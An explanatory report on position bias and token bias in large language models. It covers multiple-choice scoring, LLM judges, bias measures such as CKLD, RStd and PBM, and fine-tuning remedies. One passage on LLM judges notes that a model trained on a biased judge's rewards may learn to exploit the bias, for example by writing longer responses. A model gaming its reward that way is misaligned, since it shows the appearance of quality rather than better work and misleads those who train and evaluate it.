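# Position bias and token bias in large language models, and fine-tuning as a remedy

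## What position bias and token bias are

Position bias and token bias are systematic errors in how large language models choose among alternatives. A model with position bias favours an input because of where it appears in the prompt, whether first, last or somewhere in the middle. A model with token bias favours an answer because of the label or word that stands for it, such as the letter "A". Reordering or relabelling the options may therefore change the model's answer, even though the question is the same.

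### How a model picks a letter

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, shows how those probabilities become a test score. It uses MMLU, a widely used test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The prompt gives the question and the options, lettered A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The original scoring code then compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. The most probable token overall may not be any of these letters. In one illustration it is "Zygote",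 but the model still earns the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

Other scoring code has the model write its answer and checks the letter. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models switched to this method in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) because many commercial models no longer provide token probabilities. Both methods measure the model's knowledge of the question only through its choice of a single letter.

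Having a model choose from a list of options by letter is a fairly recent design choice. The older practice was to score the text of each answer separately, without showing the model the list. Robinson and Wingate argued for the letter format in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) because it led to much more accurate answers when a model was good at symbol binding, their term for connecting an answer to the symbol that stands for it. Models varied greatly in this skill.

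In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a deliberately trivial test to isolate the problem of matching an answer to its letter. They told models that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is, and offered four lettered colours. Every model they tried could produce the word "yellow" when asked for the word, but some could not reliably produce its letter, even though they knew the answer.

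The same researchers examined the networks' internal layers when the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X. In two of the models, the intermediate layers first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, and only later layers switched to the labels in the prompt. This shows that a model can favor the usual letters independently of anything the prompt attaches to them, but not that it prefers "A" over "B".

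### The two biases and their sum

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the standard definitions in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They drew 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was correct 250 times, so an unbiased model should pick each letter about a quarter of the time. Llama-30B picked A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%.

They named this lopsidedness in the model's choices selection bias and proposed that two biases combine to cause it. Token bias means the model gives some label tokens extra probability regardless of the options' content. Position bias means it favours options in certain places in the list.

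Researchers use these terms differently. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call token bias "label bias" in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use "token bias" more broadly, to describe reasoning that shifts when irrelevant wording in a problem changes, such as when horses become bunnies or "Linda" becomes "Bob". In this report, "token bias" means only a model's tendency to favor an answer because of its label.

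Position bias can occur without labels. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it for any prompt made of a query and several segments, whether the segments are answer options or whole documents. Performance should stay about the same under every permutation, or ordering, of the segments. Position bias is present when performance depends heavily on where the segment with the answer appears.

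### Why an ordinary prompt confounds them

Suppose the corn question has only two options, yellow and grey. An ordinary prompt labels the first option "A" and the second "B". If a model favours "A", it also favours the first option, so it is impossible to tell from its answers whether the bias is towards the letter or the position. Swapping the colours does not separate the two biases, because whichever colour moves to the top also takes the letter "A".

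Separating the effects of label and position requires two more prompts, in which "B" comes before "A". The table lists all four combinations and what two hypothetical models that ignore content would pick in each.

| Options as printed | Place and label of "yellow" | A model that always takes the first option | A model that always takes "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. yellow, B. grey | first, "A" | yellow | yellow |
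| A. grey, B. yellow | second, "B" | grey | grey |
| B. yellow, A. grey | first, "B" | yellow | grey |
| B. grey, A. yellow | second, "A" | grey | yellow |

On the two ordinary prompts at the top, the models behave identically. They differ only on the two strange ones.

The same point holds for models that do attend to content. Let *v* be the model's preference for yellow based on content alone, measured in log-odds. Let *t* be the advantage of being labelled "A" rather than "B", and *p* the advantage of being listed first rather than second. If these effects add, the model's preferences for yellow in the four rows are *v* + *t* + *p*, *v* − *t* − *p*, *v* − *t* + *p* and *v* + *t* − *p*. The ordinary prompts, in the first two rows, reveal only the sum *t* + *p*, so they can't separate the two biases. The first and third rows differ by 2*t*, which isolates the effect of the label, and the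 first and fourth differ by 2*p*, which isolates the effect of position.

The sum can also be close to zero when both biases are present. If a model favours the letter "A" but is biased against the first position, *t* and *p* can cancel, and an ordinary swap of the two colours reveals neither bias.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) based the experiments in *Unveiling Selection Biases* on these comparisons. They reversed the labels while leaving the contents in place, then reversed the order while each content kept its label, then moved the contents under fixed labels, which changes both the label and the position of each content. One drawback of the method is that a list that runs B, A is unnatural text, and a model may do worse on it for that reason alone.

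Many studies skip the extra prompts. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions in the questions of a teacher-training exam and found that some models avoid D. They acknowledged that this could not show whether the models were avoiding the letter or the fourth position. Li and colleagues use the term "position bias" throughout, but "A" always comes first in their multiple-choice tests, so those tests measure selection bias.

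### Where the biases do harm

These biases appear in three kinds of task. The first is the multiple-choice test, where they distort benchmark scores. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues moved every correct MMLU answer to slot A, Llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 67.2% to 65.3%. This reversed the ranking of the two models without any change to the models themselves.

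Those models are old, and newer ones do better, though not everywhere. Li and colleagues tested models with no worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning before the answer, and found a gap between the best and worst slot of 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no gap when it reasoned at length before answering. But on Chinese questions GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 20.8 points, even with a prompt to think step by step, so a good result in English is weak evidence about other languages.

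In the second kind of task, a model called an LLM judge compares responses and picks the better one. Its verdicts often become training data for other models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed a judge two candidate responses and used the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as preference labels. Here too, each response's label matches its position. They found position bias, especially in smaller judges, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

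Current judges vary widely in position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. In 795 cases it chose the same position both times, and in 794 of those it chose the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated its position in only 106 cases, and those choices favored one position much less strongly.

How much this matters for training is debatable. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on a biased judge's rewards may learn to exploit the bias instead of writing better responses. This is a real danger when the judge favors long responses, since a model can always write more. The warning applies less to position bias, because a model does not normally control where its response appears.

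*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) treats position bias as a problem for benchmarking but much less of one for training on AI feedback, where both responses come from the same model. No rival model gains an unfair edge in that setting, but the bias still produces wrong labels. If a judge always chose the second response, for example, its labels would contain no information about quality. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, as one would expect two attempts by the same model to be.

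In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models on a judge's verdicts. Evidently to guard against position bias, they build preference data only from pairs for which the judge prefers the same response in both orders.

The third kind of task is finding a fact among documents. A search system retrieves perhaps twenty texts, and the model has to answer from the one that contains the fact. If the model neglects the middle of a long prompt, it misses evidence placed there. The documents usually carry no answer labels, so this is position bias with little or no token bias. Li and colleagues found mostly smaller gaps on this task than in multiple-choice tests. In English, the gaps were 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2.

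### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning trains a working model further. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than correcting its answers afterwards.

The basic form of fine-tuning is supervised. The trainer collects prompts paired with the outputs they should produce, then adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. The usual objective, given in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), is to maximise the sum, over all examples and all tokens of the wanted output, of the log probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. When a question calls for a letter, the wanted output is a single token, so training raises the probability of the right letter. To remove selection bias, a trainer can show the same question in several orders, with the correct letter changing to follow the content, so that favouring one letter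 or position does not help the model predict the answer. A training set in which "C" is right too often would instead teach the model to favour "C".

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. Many debiasing experiments instead use LoRA, a shortcut that Hu and colleagues introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W*, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and trains only those two. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 2 has about 49,000. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Freezing *W* doesn't guarantee that this behavior will last through training, because every calculation uses the sum *W* + *BA*.

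Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model produces responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then trained a separate reward model on human feedback, and then applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. Where a question has a known answer, a simple check can supply the reward.

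Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model specific text token by token, while learning from feedback works on whole responses and teaches the model which are better and what to avoid. Unlike a single worked example, a reward can depend on several answers at once, so it can penalise order and label effects, such as choosing yellow in one order and grey in the other.

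Any such remedy must remove the bias and leave the model as good at its tasks as before. Removing the bias is not enough by itself, because a useless model can also be unbiased. For example, a model that always chose the shortest option would pick the same one however the options were ordered.

Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on MMLU questions in a format that hides the order of the options. They measured accuracy under different orderings, including on two question sets not used in training, and tracked how well the models predicted Wikipedia text as a check on general language ability. They also trained comparison models on the same questions in the usual format, because practice on exam questions can raise scores without reducing the bias.

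## How the biases are measured, and what each measure misses

Measures of position bias and token bias compare a model's choices with what they would be if order and labels made no difference. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another because they compare different things. Some measures need an answer key, while others need the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or several runs of each question.

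| Measure | What it compares | Answer key? | Probabilities? | Orderings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of picks | How often the model picks each label | Only to interpret the result | No | 1 |
| CKLD | Label frequencies in the picks and in the key | Yes | No | 1 |
| Largest accuracy gap | Accuracy in the best and worst slot for the right answer | Yes | No | 1 per slot |
| RStd | Recall for each label | Yes | No | 1 |
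| Fluctuation rate | Picks in the original and reversed order | No | No | 2 |
| PBM | Probability of each option's content across orderings | No | Yes | All, or a sample |
| Position consistency | A judge's picks before and after a swap | No | No | 2 |
| Direction of preference | Wins for the first and second slot | No | No | 2 |
| Repetition stability | Verdicts from identical prompts | No | No | 1 or 2, each run several times |
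| Consistent accuracy | Picks across orderings and the key | Yes | No | 2 for pairs, 24 for four options |

### Counting the labels

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the model picks a given label. Llama-30B's 34.6% share for "A" indicates bias because Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had made each letter correct equally often. Ordinary test sets are less balanced. In the ARC science questions that Wei and colleagues used, "A" was correct 22.6% of the time and "B" 26.5%, so even a perfect model would pick "B" more often than "A".

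Choice Kullback–Leibler divergence (CKLD) allows for this by comparing the picks with the key. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, give the formula as

CKLD = Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of questions whose correct label is *i*, and *qᵢ* is the share of questions on which the model picks *i*. The score is zero when the two sets of shares match. For Llama-30B's balanced sample every *pᵢ* is 0.25, and the result is about 0.04 with natural logarithms.

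Because CKLD divides by *qᵢ*, it is infinite when a model never picks a label that is sometimes correct, unless the researcher adds a small constant to the shares. This would happen with Llama-2-7B, which never picked "D" in Wei and colleagues' ARC test.

A more basic weakness is that both measures use only totals. A model that ignored the questions and picked letters at random in the same proportions as the answer key would have a CKLD of about zero. High accuracy can also hide bias. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, even a strong preference for "A" on the other 5% hardly changes the totals.

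### Moving the right answer

Another approach is to move the right answer to each slot in turn. The gap that Li and colleagues report between the best and worst slot is

Δ = maxₖ *aₖ* − minₖ *aₖ*

where *aₖ* is the accuracy when the right answer is always in slot *k*.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-30B with the right answer moved to each position in turn. Its accuracy was 68.2% with the answer always at A, 54.1% at B, 50.1% at C and 41.2% at D. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 68.2 − 41.2 = 27.0 points. The mean is 53.4%, so the four deviations are 14.8, 0.7, −3.3 and −12.2 points. Their squares average 94.8, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 9.7 points. The model's ordinary score of 53.1% is almost the same as the four-position mean and doesn't show the effect of the answer's position.

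The gap depends only on the slots with the highest and lowest accuracy. Accuracies of 70, 50, 50 and 50 have the same gap as 70, 70, 50 and 50, although their standard deviations are 8.7 and 10. The gap also can't be negative, so chance differences between slots tend to inflate it. Li and colleagues' document tests used 500 questions per language, so GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English amounts to about ten questions, which is weak evidence of any bias.

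RStd, the standard deviation of recalls, estimates the same kind of spread without moving anything. The recall *rᵢ* is the share of questions with correct label *i* that the model answers with *i*. With *n* labels and a mean recall of *r̄*,

RStd = √[(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)²]

If the right answers are placed at random, the questions whose answer is "A" are a random sample of the test, so the recall for "A" estimates the accuracy the model would have if every right answer were at A. RStd would equal the 9.7 points above if the estimates for all the letters were exact.

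This reasoning fails if the correct answers aren't placed randomly. If the hardest questions had their answers at D, recall for "D" would be low even without any bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the options and found little change in the measured bias. They report RStd in percentage points, such as 5.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, while Guda and colleagues would write the same value as 0.055.

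### Balanced labels, unstable answers

A model can pick each label equally often and still change every answer when the options are reordered. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, always choosing the first response in 50 pairs and the second in the other 50, whatever they contain. It picks "A" and "B" 50 times each, and if the better response comes first in half of each group, its recall is 50% for both labels. Its CKLD, RStd and accuracy gap are all zero, but swapping the responses reverses all 100 verdicts.

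Real models show a milder form of this. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had three models compare pairs of documents and pairs of responses. Within a single dataset, the same model favoured the earlier item in some pairs and the later item in others.

Balance can improve while stability gets worse. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues applied UniBias, which masks the parts of a network that favour particular labels, to Llama-3.1-8B. They tested it on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is objectively better. The labels became much better balanced, with RStd falling from 0.216 to 0.050 and CKLD from 0.627 to 0.019. But the model picked the same response in both orders on only 23.0% of pairs, down from 34.8%.

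To find such flips, researchers have to compare answers to the same question in different orders. The simplest measure is Wei and colleagues' fluctuation rate,

FR = (1/*N*) Σⱼ 1[*cⱼ* ≠ *c′ⱼ*]

where *N* is the number of questions, *cⱼ* is the content the model picks for question *j* in the original order, and *c′ⱼ* is its pick after a reversal. The bracket counts 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. Wei and colleagues calculated a separate rate for each of their three reversals, so the rates for labels alone and for order alone keep token bias and position bias apart.

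The fluctuation rate uses only two of the 24 possible orders of four options, the original and its reverse. Reversal swaps the first option with the fourth and the second with the third, so the middle two stay in the middle. A model that considered only those two and picked the longer one would have a fluctuation rate of zero, even though moving its chosen option to the edge of the list would change its answer.

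The rate also does not measure the size of a change. With two options, a drop in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

### Variance in the probabilities

Guda and colleagues' Permutation Bias Metric (PBM) uses the probabilities themselves. For a question with *n* options,

PBM = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Var_π[*P*(*oᵢ* | π)]

where *P*(*oᵢ* | π) is the probability that the model gives to the content of option *i* under ordering π. The variance runs over all *n*! orderings, which is 24 for four options and 40,320 for eight. Guda and colleagues used at most 24 per question. They also calculated the probabilities over the option labels alone, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary.

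For example, a model choosing between options A and B might give A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The mean is 0.65 and each value is 0.25 away from it, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. B's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6, which have the same variance, so the PBM is 0.0625. The model's choice also flips, from A when A comes first (0.9 against 0.1) to B when B comes first (0.6 against 0.4).

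Log-odds show how much of this is bias. A probability of 0.9 is 2.20 in log-odds, and 0.4 is −0.41. Half the sum of these log-odds, 0.90, is the preference based on content, and half their difference, 1.30, is the combined effect of label and position. The choice flips because this effect is larger than the preference.

On an easier question, where the preference based on content is 4, the same push of 1.30 gives probabilities of about 0.995 and 0.937. The variance is only 0.0008, more than seventy times smaller than before. PBM therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on the bias. This may partly explain why Guda and colleagues found the highest values on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions and the hardest of their four tests. A model that has learned more about a subject can have a lower PBM even if the push from labels and positions is just as strong.

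A low score also doesn't prove that a remedy works. Suppose the option in the two-option example is the right answer, and three remedies change its probabilities as follows.

| Probability of the right answer when first, when second | PBM | Result in the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4 (before any remedy) | 0.0625 | Right once, wrong once |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | Right twice |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | A tie both times |
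| 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | Wrong twice |

All three remedies bring the PBM to zero, but only the first is useful. A model that always gives 0.5 has no order effect because it has no preference. The last remedy is worse than doing nothing, since the biased model was right in one order. Only accuracy distinguishes these cases, so researchers need to report it alongside any bias score.

Guda and colleagues recognised that a model can score well on PBM by spreading probability evenly over the options, so they add a penalty for this when they use PBM as a training loss. The penalty rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct, so it is the same when the correct option has a probability of 0.1 as when it has 0.9.

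After training, Llama-3.2-3B's PBM on MedMCQA fell from 0.0167 to 0.0000, a perfect score to four decimal places, but its accuracy also fell, from 37.0% to 32.1%, on questions where guessing gives 25%. The reported fluctuation rate was still 21%. When probabilities move so little, an answer can flip only if the leading options are almost tied, so these figures suggest that the model had moved towards giving every option the same probability, despite the penalty.

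### Two orders for a judge

A judge that compares two responses can see them in only two orders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measures consistency as the percentage of cases in which the judge's result stays the same after a swap. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this position consistency. If *J*(*a*, *b*) is the response that the judge picks when *a* comes first,

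position consistency = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*J*(*a*, *b*) = *J*(*b*, *a*)]

The remaining share of pairs is the conflict rate, which some papers call the flip rate.

Papers define consistency differently when there are more than two responses to compare. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests up to four answers and counts any change across orders as an inconsistency. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use four-option questions and measure the share of the 24 possible orderings that produce the most common answer. A model that gives the same answer in 23 of the 24 orderings would score zero on that question under the first definition and 96% under the second.

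The lenient score also has a higher minimum. A model that always picks slot A picks each option in six of the 24 orderings and scores 25%, whereas a judge that always picks the first of two responses scores zero. A consistency of 40% on four options is therefore only 15 points above the minimum.

Position consistency doesn't show which slot a judge prefers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measure the strength of the preference as |*P*(A) − 0.5|, where *P*(A) is the first slot's share of wins over both orders. Each response appears once in each slot, so a judge without position bias gives the first slot half the wins if there are no ties. The absolute value removes the direction of the preference, so researchers should also report whether *P*(A) is above or below one half.

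Suppose a judge sees each pair in both orders. Let *F* be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot both times, and *S* the share on which it picks the second slot both times. Without ties, the conflict rate is *F* + *S*. The directional bias is *P*(A) − 0.5, where *P*(A) is the share of all judgments that pick the first slot, and it equals (*F* − *S*)/2. Preferences for opposite slots therefore cancel in the directional measure, though both raise the conflict rate. A judge that picked the first slot both times on 50 pairs and the second slot both times on another 50 would have a conflict rate of 100% and a directional bias of zero.

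Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human preferences. Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 had similar flip rates, 18.9% and 18.1%, but directional scores of 0.192 and 0.020. Qwen's score exceeds half its flip rate, the maximum the formula above allows. MT-Bench allows ties, and many tie verdicts lower *P*(A) even when a judge favors neither slot, so Qwen's score may overstate its preference.

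### Separating order from chance

A judge's verdict may change after a swap even if order has no effect, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a judge picks response X with probability 0.8 in either order. It has no position bias, but a single swap test would give a conflict rate of about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

Running the judge several times in each order shows how much disagreement is due to chance. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and *q* the probability that it picks X when X comes second. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the two orders. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when order makes no difference.

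With the earlier values of 0.9 and 0.4, two runs disagree 58% of the time if the order differs and 33% of the time if it is the same. The difference is 0.25, exactly four times the PBM of 0.0625. Repeated runs can therefore be used to estimate the PBM of a judge whose probabilities are not available.

Vardasbi and colleagues define two stricter tests. A judge has repetition consistency on an ordered pair if all *n* runs give the same verdict. It has permutation consistency if it meets that standard in both orders and picks the same winner in each. Both are harder to achieve as *n* grows, so a result means little without the number of runs.

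They ran each order 12 times and found that, for about 94% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, at least one of the two orders gave the same verdict every time. They suggest that a verdict is steady when the judge's preference and its position bias favor the same response, and varies when they conflict. If so, repeating only one order can be misleading, because it may be the steady one.

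Repetition stability also explains the difference between the two judges tested by Norman and colleagues, who ran each prompt three to five times and calculated test–retest reliability, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, so almost all its flips must come from the change of order. MiniMax M2.7 scored 0.888, so some of its flips would probably have happened without a swap. High stability doesn't rule out position bias, however, because a judge that always chose the first response would score 1.

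These runs used a temperature of 0, which is meant to make the model choose its most probable token every time. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), differences in how the provider batches requests and rounds numbers can still change a verdict.

Yagubyan's main experiment mixes the effects of order and chance. Two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, with the order randomised between runs. The flip rate, here the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. Under this design, a judge that always chose the first response shown would pick each response about half the time, as would a judge that chose at random. The 13.6% is therefore a fair estimate of how unreliable a single randomly ordered verdict is, but it doesn't show how much of that unreliability comes from position bias.

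### Right in both orders, or right by majority

Consistent accuracy measures stability and correctness in one score, so a model can't score well just by giving the same answer every time. In the 2026 study of permutation-aware training by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, a model gets credit on a pair only if it is right in both orders, and on a four-option question if its most common answer across the 24 orderings is right.

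The rule for pairs is strict. Each pair on which the model flips is right in exactly one order, so without ties

average accuracy = consistent accuracy + ½ × conflict rate

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 59.6% on MT-Bench, which looks better than guessing. But it contradicted itself on 74.8% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. It got each of those pairs right in only one order, and they contributed 37.4 points of its accuracy. Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it got right in both orders, was 22.2%.

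The majority rule is much easier to satisfy. If a model picks the right option in 10 of the 24 orderings and spreads the other 14 over the three wrong options, it gets full credit for the question even though most of its answers are wrong. Consistent accuracy can therefore exceed ordinary accuracy, which is impossible under the rule for pairs. On ARC, the same untrained Llama model had an average accuracy of 73.0% and a consistent accuracy of 78.9%. Because the second figure is based on a vote over 24 runs, it doesn't show how reliably the model answers a question it sees once.

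## Controlled experiments on multiple-choice questions

By 2023 several researchers had noticed that models change their answers when the options are reordered, and most attributed this to position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the letters labeling the options were the cause. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning with five options per question.

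When the correct answer on MMLU was moved between positions, the position with the highest accuracy varied by model. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.2% with the answer at C and 60.9% with it at D. Falcon-40B also did best at C, but its instruction-tuned version scored 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. Llama-2-70B varied less, from 61.5% to 68.6%. This test cannot separate token bias from position bias because each letter stays in the same position.

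### Taking the labels away

To separate position bias from token bias, Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they shuffled the option letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appeared in each position about equally often, so any imbalance between letters came from the letters themselves. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option, so any remaining imbalance came from position.

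The table gives their results for GPT-3.5-turbo, along with three milder changes to the prompt. RStd is in percentage points.

| Prompt | MMLU: RStd | MMLU: accuracy | ARC: RStd | ARC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
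| Instruction to ignore order | 6.1 | 66.3% | 3.9 | 84.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8% | 3.4 | 84.5% |

Shuffling the option letters hardly changed the imbalance, but removing them almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias is a main cause of selection bias, and that position bias exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the two experiments together make a good case that the letters are the main cause of the imbalance, though neither result would be enough alone. Suppose position had twice the effect of the letters, in the opposite direction. The ordinary prompt would then show an imbalance as large as the letters' own, but reversed, and shuffling would leave its size unchanged even though position had the stronger effect. Deleting the letters would then have doubled the imbalance, but it fell by four fifths.

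The case is weaker for the open models. Deleting the labels usually lowered their RStd on MMLU, and the average over all 20 models fell by 6.4 points. But Llama-30B fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and Llama-2-13B rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in models like Llama-2-13B, token bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other.

Removing the letters also introduced a confound, because the software then compared the probabilities of the four option texts, adjusted for length. An option with common wording scores well under this method in any position, so the change in scoring could weaken position effects as well as letter effects. This problem does not affect GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote out its choice.

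Zheng and colleagues advised against deleting labels as a remedy because it usually lowered accuracy, by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. In their own tests with five worked examples in the prompt, however, deleting the labels raised average accuracy on all three tests, by 1.2 to 4.0 points.

### Rare symbols instead of letters

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, were studying leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. They found that small changes to MMLU's format could move a model by up to eight places. They also repeated the shuffling experiment on 11 models, and called it inconclusive because the results varied so much:

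| Model | RStd, ordinary order | RStd, shuffled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.5 | 23.7 | −9.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 12.8 | 5.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.2 | 3.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 11.0 | 1.9 | −2.3 |
| Yi-34B | 5.2 | 4.6 | −3.8 |

It is fair to call the results inconclusive for language models in general, but the individual rows are still informative. If RStd here compares letters, as in the original experiment, then most of Llama-2-70B-chat's imbalance came from position, because it vanished once the letters no longer had fixed places. Llama-2-7B's result is harder to interpret. Position may have been offsetting a strong letter preference, or the jumbled list may just have disrupted its answers, since it lost more accuracy than any other model.

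Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the answer letters with œ, §, ü and a Cyrillic letter to avoid jumbled alphabets. These symbols have no natural order, so a shuffled list looks no odder than an unshuffled one, but they rarely appear as answer labels in the text models are trained on. On the full MMLU, accuracy fell for all 11 models, and none showed less selection bias. The accuracy of Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped from 54.5% to 29.9%, close to guessing, while its selection bias, measured by RStd, rose from 4.0 to 39.1. Llama-2-70B lost only 2.8 points of accuracy, and its RStd stayed at 3.2.

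They then shuffled the symbols while leaving the option texts in place, using three MMLU subjects whose questions they had checked by hand. The RStd of Llama-2-70B-chat fell from 29.5 to 15.8, which suggests that position had caused some of its bias. The RStd of Llama-2-7B rose slightly, from 25.8 to 28.6.

Only large changes are meaningful here, because the three subjects have just 100 questions each. With about 75 questions per label, an unbiased model that is right 40% of the time would show an RStd of around 5 by chance. Alzahrani and colleagues say they could not quantify how much each source of bias contributes or explain why the biases occur.

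Another of their experiments helps interpret low RStd scores. They scored each option's text without showing the model the list of options, so neither the options' letters nor their positions could affect the answer. On the full MMLU, RStd still ranged from 1.0 to 3.8. GPT-3.5-turbo's score of 1.0 without labels is therefore about as low as the measure goes, and a model with an RStd of 3 may have no selection bias.

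### Reversing one thing at a time

Wei and colleagues counted changed answers instead of comparing letters. They ran six models on six tests and calculated a separate fluctuation rate for each of their three reversals.

Their results for the stronger models seem to contradict Zheng and colleagues. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 24.2% of its answers when the labels changed places and 31.0% when the options did. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models were more sensitive to labels in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often only slightly.

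The clearest cases come from Winogrande, where the model chooses between two ways to fill a blank in a sentence. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

| Model | Labels reversed | Order reversed, labels kept with their options | Ordinary swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

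The 7B model consistently chose the same position in the list regardless of its letter, while the 13B model, and mostly the 70B model, chose the same letter regardless of its position. These behaviors are close to those of the two content-blind models imagined earlier with the yellow and grey options, and an ordinary swap test could not have distinguished them. All three models scored between 44% and 49% on this test, no better than guessing, so they had little basis for choosing an answer other than its letter or position.

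### Why GPT-3.5 gives two different answers

The studies disagree about whether option letters or option order affects GPT-3.5 more. They used versions of the model released some months apart, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the difference in measures probably explains more. When order pushes answers in opposite directions on different questions, the effects cancel in RStd, but the fluctuation rate counts each one. A preference for "C" pushes answers in the same direction on every question, so RStd detects it easily. Order can therefore change more answers while letters cause more of the overall lean.

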